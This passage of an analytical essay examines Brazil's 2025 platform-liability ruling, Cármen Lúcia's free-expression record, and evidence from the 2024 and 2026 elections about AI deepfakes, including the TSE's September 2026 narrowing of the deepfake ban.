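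Outside the court, the free-expression organisation Artigo 19 (2025) warned that companies would remove lawful posts as a precaution. It said the ruling had taken the exceptional rule for intimate images and applied it to crimes and unlawful acts in general. EFF, an American digital-rights group, made the same point but acknowledged that the court had kept some safeguards.

A moderator can usually recognise an intimate image at a glance, but may need a lawyer to tell whether an article about a mayor's business dealings is unlawful. The mayor cannot force the article's removal by calling it defamatory, because that still takes a judge. But he can call it a breach of privacy or report the account as fake, and the platform then has to decide at its own risk.

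Barata (2025), a specialist in freedom of expression, goes further in *Brazil Supreme Court Ruling Redefines Framework for Platform Liability*, arguing that the threat of liability gives private companies, many of them foreign, the power to decide which speech is legal. He worries most about content that glorifies a coup or the violent abolition of democracy, because the legal definitions are broad and political speech deserves the most protection. He would prefer duties of transparency, fair procedures and appeals under an independent regulator, which Brazil does not have. His outline of the decision follows Fux's opinion, in which a complaint was enough for attacks on honour too. The binding text protects speech more on that point, but his argument about anti-democratic content still fully applies.

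Two details of the ruling strengthen the objection. According to the STF's summary, platforms must take care that the gravest content is not even published (*não sejam sequer publicados*), which means filtering it before anyone has seen it. And if a company wrongly removes a post under this duty, the author can ask a court to restore it, but the company will not have to pay compensation. Since the company may have to pay if it leaves too much up, it has an incentive to remove too much.

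However, the justices required every platform to run a complaints system, give users due process and publish annual reports. They ruled out liability without fault. They also asked Congress to write a better law, which partly answers Fachin's complaint that the court was doing the legislature's job.

Cármen Lúcia answered the charge of censorship by saying that the Constitution forbids censorship. That addresses the fear that the state will ban opinions, but not the argument of Artigo 19 and Barata, who fear that nervous companies will delete lawful posts without any official asking them to. The accounts of her vote contain no reply to that argument. She could have said that platforms were deleting posts under their own rules long before 2025, often without an explanation, and that users now at least have a right to one.

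### The blocks of October 2026

The first large test came during the 2026 general election. Two Brazilian advocacy groups, Sleeping Giants Brasil and Conectas, gathered more than a thousand reports of blocks and suspensions they considered arbitrary on Meta's networks, which include Facebook and Instagram. Vilela (2026), in *STF e Marco Civil*, written for the newspaper Gazeta do Povo, blamed the STF. She argued that Meta feared heavy fines and stepped up automated moderation, which cannot recognise irony or political context. The restrictions affected politicians, journalists and social movements, and President Lula's campaign complained to the TSE that its posts were reaching fewer people.

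In Vilela's reading, the companies feared the courts too much. Civil society groups instead told the TSE that the platforms were acting to destabilise the election, according to Jornal de Uberaba's *Sociedade civil manifesta preocupação ao TSE por censura nas redes* (2026).

Fear of liability explains deletions well but a drop in reach less well, because a company that thinks a post unlawful gains little protection by showing it to fewer people. Without a figure for earlier years, a thousand complaints also cannot show that wrongful blocks increased. The TSE was unlikely to find the cause because, as the rapporteur noted in *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), the procedure for such complaints leaves no room for expert technical evidence. The critics had predicted this kind of episode, but it does not yet prove them right.

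### "Shut up" is dead

Her critics also cite her own record against her. In 2015 the STF struck down restrictions that had let people block unauthorised biographies of themselves. In her vote, Cármen Lúcia used a line that many Brazilians still associate with her, *cala a boca já morreu* (roughly "'shut up' is dead and gone"), a playground retort to anyone who tries to silence you.

In October 2022, at the TSE, she joined a decision to hold back *Quem Mandou Matar Jair Bolsonaro?* (Who Ordered the Killing of Jair Bolsonaro?), a documentary by the production company Brasil Paralelo, until after the election. The justification was that the country was in a *situação excepcionalíssima*, a most exceptional situation.

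Vilela (2026), in *Histórico complacente de Cármen Lúcia contradiz discurso em sessão tensa do STF*, compares the two votes and calls the second censorship. She wrote the article after Cármen Lúcia apologised to Brazilians over a quarrelsome STF session that September. Gazeta do Povo is a persistent critic of the court, and the article is accusatory, but the comparison is fair. Both cases were about stopping a work before the public could see it, and a film about a candidate loses much of its point after the election.

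The 2022 decision had some justification, since it had an end date and a court cannot rerun an election as easily as it can award damages to the subject of a biography. But the same reasoning could apply to almost any film released in the last weeks of a campaign. An exception needs a limit that other judges can apply. With the words "most exceptional", the court conveyed how strongly it felt but did not set such a limit.

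She was still using the earlier line in 2023, as the title of her essay on free expression in the STF's *O olhar dos Ministros do Supremo Tribunal Federal sobre a Constituição Cidadã*, a volume for the Constitution's thirty-fifth anniversary. Her 2025 vote is easier to reconcile with her 2015 position than the documentary case is, because most of the new platform rules apply after publication and leave the final decision to a judge. The filtering of grave crimes is an exception.

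She has been firmer when an officeholder does the silencing. In a case about whether a president may block citizens on social media, she voted to make Bolsonaro unblock a journalist on X. Teixeira (2026) reported in *Cármen Lúcia manda arquivar ação contra possibilidade de presidente bloquear cidadãos* that she closed the case in November 2026 because he was no longer president. But she added that those who govern may not shut out their critics, according to Abrão (2026) in *Cármen Lúcia arquiva ação contra Bolsonaro por bloqueio de jornalista no X*.

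## Did the elections of 2024 and 2026 bear out her warnings?

Her warnings came true in part. Judges had trouble keeping up with AI fakes in 2024, and in 2026 the TSE settled what counts as a deepfake only a month before the vote. But observers found few deceptive AI videos in public view in 2024, and the figures from the two elections don't show whether fakes changed how anyone voted.

To show that AI deception is widespread, researchers would have to sample campaign posts without knowing which are fake, then count the fakes. To show that it spreads faster than the courts can act, they would need the dates of each post, complaint, court order and removal, and an estimate of how many people saw the post before it was removed. The effect on votes is the hardest to establish. Researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see a fake, and preferably ask them beforehand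 how they intend to vote.

### Twenty videos on TikTok

The best attempt to measure AI use in 2024 came from Transparência Eleitoral Brasil, an election observation group. *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras*, by the group's coordinator, Santano, describes how the observers followed short TikTok videos from 4 September to 28 October, the day after the run-off. They chose TikTok after Meta announced the end of CrowdTangle, a free tool that researchers had used to track public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

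The observers searched TikTok for terms such as "AI" and "deepfakes" combined with "election". They also monitored 975 accounts belonging to candidates for mayor and council, influencers and media outlets, and worked with another project that was tracking AI. They then ran the videos they selected through TrueMedia, a free detection tool that estimates how likely it is that someone used AI. They ended up with 20 videos.

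Santano describes the 20 as mostly humorous or satirical, without counting each kind, and reports that none had a wide enough impact to affect a race. Some were jokes about a romance between Tabata Amaral and Pablo Marçal, rivals for mayor of São Paulo. Santano warns that such jokes may still be the crime of political violence against women, which supports Cármen Lúcia's concern for women who stand for office.

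The method partly explains why the count of 20 is so low. A person who forges a video to deceive voters is unlikely to put "deepfake" in the caption, so the keyword search mostly finds posts that admit to using AI or discuss it. The monitored accounts belonged largely to people with reputations to protect, and an anonymous account created for a single smear could easily escape notice. Santano also doesn't say how many videos the observers reviewed, so readers can't calculate a rate.

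Santano concludes that the results confirm the initial effectiveness of the TSE's rules, but they don't, because the study doesn't compare this election with one held without the rules, and the observers had expected mostly satire from the start. Still, the finding counts against the strongest version of the warning. If candidates had been openly posting deceptive deepfakes on a large scale, observers watching 975 accounts for almost eight weeks should have found more than 20 suspects.

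### What reached the courts in 2024

Leite and Azeredo (2025), in *A regulamentação do uso da inteligência artificial pela Resolução-TSE n. 23.732/2024*, found 310 rulings by the regional electoral courts between March and December 2024 that contained the phrase "artificial intelligence". That number overstates the count of AI fakes, since some of the rulings did not discuss the AI rules at all. The search also undercounted disputes because it left out decisions by single judges, who usually issue the urgent removal orders.

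The individual cases are more informative than the total. In Maranhão, someone put a false soundtrack on a video of a woman who planned to run for mayor. The clip insulted her, suggested that she had committed electoral corruption and urged people not to vote for her. It appeared in an open WhatsApp group with more than 700 members before the campaign advertising period began on 16 August. The regional court ruled that the clip was an illegal deepfake in October, the month of the vote and at least six weeks after the clip appeared. A local judge may have acted sooner, but until then members could forward it.

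This supports what Cármen Lúcia said about speed, but a case from Sergipe points to a different problem. A cloned voice, again on WhatsApp, made a mayoral candidate appear to praise an opponent. The regional court accepted that the video was fake but found no violation, because nobody had shown that it spread widely enough to distort the race. The deepfake ban, as she drafted it, is absolute and requires no such proof, so regional judges were already softening it in its first year.

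The judges could also be strict. In Santa Luzia, another town in Maranhão, an edited Instagram video made local politicians appear to introduce themselves as members of a *quadrilha*, which means both a June festival dance and a criminal gang. The court conceded that a lawyer might find the editing crude. But the town had about 45,000 voters with all levels of schooling, and the judges thought the video could harm both the candidate and the fairness of the election. In Icatu, also in Maranhão, the same court allowed a fake television bulletin because it considered it a joke. In the bulletin, a famous newsreader announced that the town's councillors, missing for three years, had turned up.

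Proving manipulation also took time. In Minas Gerais, a trial judge found that a council candidate had used a manipulated video, barred her from office for eight years and fined her R$50,000. The regional court annulled the judgment because no expert had examined the audio. The rapporteur could see cuts in the video but could not say with certainty that anyone had used AI. In Pernambuco, the judges thought the dubbing in the clips was so obvious that they needed no expert. They held two citizens responsible for sharing the clips, regardless of who had made them, and took WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label as evidence that the clips had gone viral.

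Waiting for an expert to examine a recording may delay a court's ruling until after the election. Cármen Lúcia's call for early action also has to address the risk that a court ruling without expert advice will punish someone for an authentic recording.

Leite and Azeredo chose these cases because they discussed the rules in some depth, so they aren't a representative sample. The two studies also aren't entirely independent, because the TSE's journal published Leite and Azeredo's while Cármen Lúcia was president of the court, and the training school of Bahia's electoral court published Santano's.

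### Stronger warnings after a quiet election

Cármen Lúcia did not tone down her warnings after 2024, and by June 2026 she was calling AI a new kind of challenge.

She had some reason for her warnings. The fact-checking agency Lupa found a 308 per cent increase in AI-made fake content between 2024 and 2025, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). (Taken literally, that means the amount more than quadrupled.) A fact-checker's figures depend partly on what it decides to check, but that alone is unlikely to explain a change of this size. The increase is all the more notable because Brazil had a nationwide election in 2024 but not in 2025.

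So the calm of 2024 was weak evidence that 2026 would be calm too. Santano also warned that the TSE's rules might be inadequate by the next election because the technology was developing so quickly.

### The court narrows the ban

Cármen Lúcia had left the TSE by the time the 2026 campaign began. On 14 August, Fuzeira's *O que esperar do veredicto do TSE sobre o uso de deepfakes* (2026) reported that the court's justices were split on the scope of her ban and unsure how to punish campaigns that used AI. They discussed the subject in private, and as of 19 August they had set no date for a judgment, according to O Dia's *Ministros do TSE fazem reunião fechada sobre IA nas eleições* (2026).

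The TSE had to make a decision after Jair Bolsonaro's party, the PL, showed a video in which an AI-generated likeness of the former president endorsed his son Flávio. The party showed it at the convention that made Flávio its candidate for president. The federation that includes President Lula's party, the PT, asked the TSE for an urgent order, arguing that the video was both early campaigning and a forbidden deepfake.

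The federation had a strong case based on the wording of the ban, which applies even to an authorised likeness. But on 25 August André Mendonça proposed distinguishing deepfakes from AI content in general, for the sake of legal certainty (Richter, 2026, *Mendonça propõe tese para julgamento sobre deep fake no TSE*).

The TSE ruled on 1 September. Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026) sets out the result:

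- AI content is a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to simulate a real recording, and if its purpose is to create, reproduce or alter a person's image, voice or statements.
- The ban applies only to electoral advertising (five votes to two).
- Streaming a party convention online does not automatically turn an endorsement made there into early campaigning (four votes to three).

The court also refused, by four votes to three, the urgent order against the Bolsonaro video. Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira voted with the rapporteur, Nunes Marques. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, Floriano de Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha dissented.

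Toffoli, who had joined the TSE after Cármen Lúcia left, cast a decisive vote. In July, at a seminar in the Dominican Republic, he had drawn attention to the strictness of Brazil's AI rules (TSE, 2026). The outcome is hard to reconcile with the "absolute ban" that Cármen Lúcia presented in 2024, though she would not necessarily have voted differently.

The ruling is easier to reconcile with her speeches. She saw the new danger of AI in verisimilitude, the last of her five Vs. Coura (2026), in *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição*, reported that the majority required a degree of realism and *verossimilhança*, the same word she used, for a deepfake. The forged school-bus video would still be illegal as campaign advertising, because its maker wants people to take it for a recording. A cartoon in which the same candidate drives the buses off a cliff would probably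 now fall outside the deepfake ban, though a campaign would still have to label it.

This sensibly resolves the ambiguity in the original clause and protects satire. But it is hard to decide whose judgment of a clip should count. The judges in the Santa Luzia case thought voters could be fooled even by editing that a lawyer would call crude, while a TSE justice watching the same clip on a large screen might find it harmless. The limit to electoral advertising could also tempt parties to show their most persuasive fakes at conventions and let supporters spread the clips.

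The court was cautious about removal too. In an interim ruling that Migalhas hosted in August 2026, the TSE ordered the removal of one specific post and barred its republication without the required AI notice. To protect political criticism, it declined for the time being to order automatic blocking, general removal or advance warnings to other platforms. The justices distinguished criticism, which expresses a judgment, from an accusation that a candidate did something specific and checkable. That is a good distinction, but the narrow order does not solve the problem of copies, because a platform that nobody has notified may not know it has to remove them.

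The ruling of 1 September could affect more than 50 cases, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). The cases included videos that simulated political endorsements and others about opinion polls that did not exist. This figure and the 310 rulings of 2024 do not show that AI cases declined, because the first counts disputes that depended on a single legal question and the second counts regional rulings that contained a phrase.

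She worried that a video would spread before a judge could stop it. The timing bears out part of her warning, though in a way she may not have intended. The legal definition did not arrive until two and a half years after the TSE adopted the ban, about two weeks into the official campaign.

### A steroid, and a dispute about closing time

Alexandre de Moraes, who had presided over the TSE when it adopted the ban, stayed closest to her original approach. On 21 August 2026 he called AI an *anabolizante* (anabolic steroid) for electoral disinformation and presented the loss of office as one of the main deterrents, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Moraes diz que IA é anabolizante para desinformação eleitoral* (2026). The comparison is apt, perhaps more so than her "new kind of challenge", since a steroid strengthens something already there. But a deterrent works only if people expect the penalty,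 and eleven days later the TSE made the offence harder to prove.

Nunes Marques took the threat seriously but spoke of it more calmly. After the first round on 4 October, he said there had been no sign of foreign interference and that the plan agreed with the platforms had worked. *Nunes Marques diz que El Niño e abstenção são principais preocupações* (Maia, 2026) reported that his main concerns for the run-off were abstention and the El Niño weather pattern. His claim that the plan worked is hard to check without knowing how many posts the platforms removed, how quickly, and how many of them were lawful. A thousand or more complaints about arbitrary blocks on Meta's networks that month suggest that removing too much was also a danger.

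Nunes Marques sounded more worried three weeks later. On the eve of the run-off, he asked voters in a national broadcast to be vigilant and think critically about the news (Agência Brasil's *Nunes Marques pede vigilância e senso crítico com notícias no 2º turno*, 2026). On 25 October, the day of the vote, he acknowledged that disinformation had been more intense in the second round. He said the court had reinforced its teams and increased its contact with the platforms, and that more of the questions it was handling now concerned the security of electronic voting (Câmara dos Deputados' *Presidente do TSE destaca uso de ferramentas tecnológicas contra a desinformação*).

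None of those remarks singled out AI. Lula won re-election with more than 64 million votes, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Nunes Marques confirma reeleição de Lula e critica prorrogação da votação* (2026). Borges's *A estratégia de Nunes Marques para evitar teorias da conspiração na apuração* (2026) describes the day as marked by a court order to extend voting hours and by criticism of the TSE and the STF. A real dispute about closing time can feed suspicion about the count without a deepfake. This part of the 2026 election fits Cármen Lúcia's older concern about trust in the voting system better than her newer one about synthetic video.

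### Deterred, overstated or hidden?

There are three plausible explanations for the small number of deceptive AI videos that observers found in 2024. The rules may have deterred campaigns from using them. The threat may have been smaller than Cármen Lúcia thought. Or more of these videos may have circulated in private messages that the observers could not see.

A low count on public accounts is consistent with all three, so the TikTok study doesn't distinguish between them. The court cases help a little. They show that people did send deepfakes through WhatsApp groups, and that a regional court could dismiss a case over a proven fake because nobody had shown that it went viral. Before going to court, a victim has to learn of the clip, usually because someone inside the group passes it on. Court records will therefore miss many private fakes, but we don't know whether the number is in the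 hundreds or the hundreds of thousands.

A candidate can lose an office over a deepfake, while an anonymous supporter has much less to fear. If the rules deterred people, deceptive fakes should therefore have become rarer among candidates than among everyone else. The two citizens in Pernambuco fit that pattern, but candidates' habit of leaving dirty work to supporters, which is much older than AI, could also explain it.

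A comparison over time would be better. The technology institute ITS Rio made one for a different rule, the ban on chatbots that recommend candidates. For *Boca de IA* (2026), it asked AI systems "who should I vote for?" in March, before the rule took effect, and again in May. A similar test of the deepfake ban would need a count from before February 2024, when the tools were weaker and fewer people used them. Even with a good count, the comparison could not separate the effect of the rules from the effect of better technology.

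The claim about votes remains the least tested. Santano's finding that no video had a wide impact concerns reach, but a fake seen only by a WhatsApp group of 700 people could still decide a close race for mayor in a small town, even though it would be negligible in a presidential election. To find out, researchers would have to ask voters in such towns what arrived in their groups, whether they believed it and whether they had already chosen a candidate. Even a few hundred honest answers would be better evidence on her central claim than another count of court rulings.
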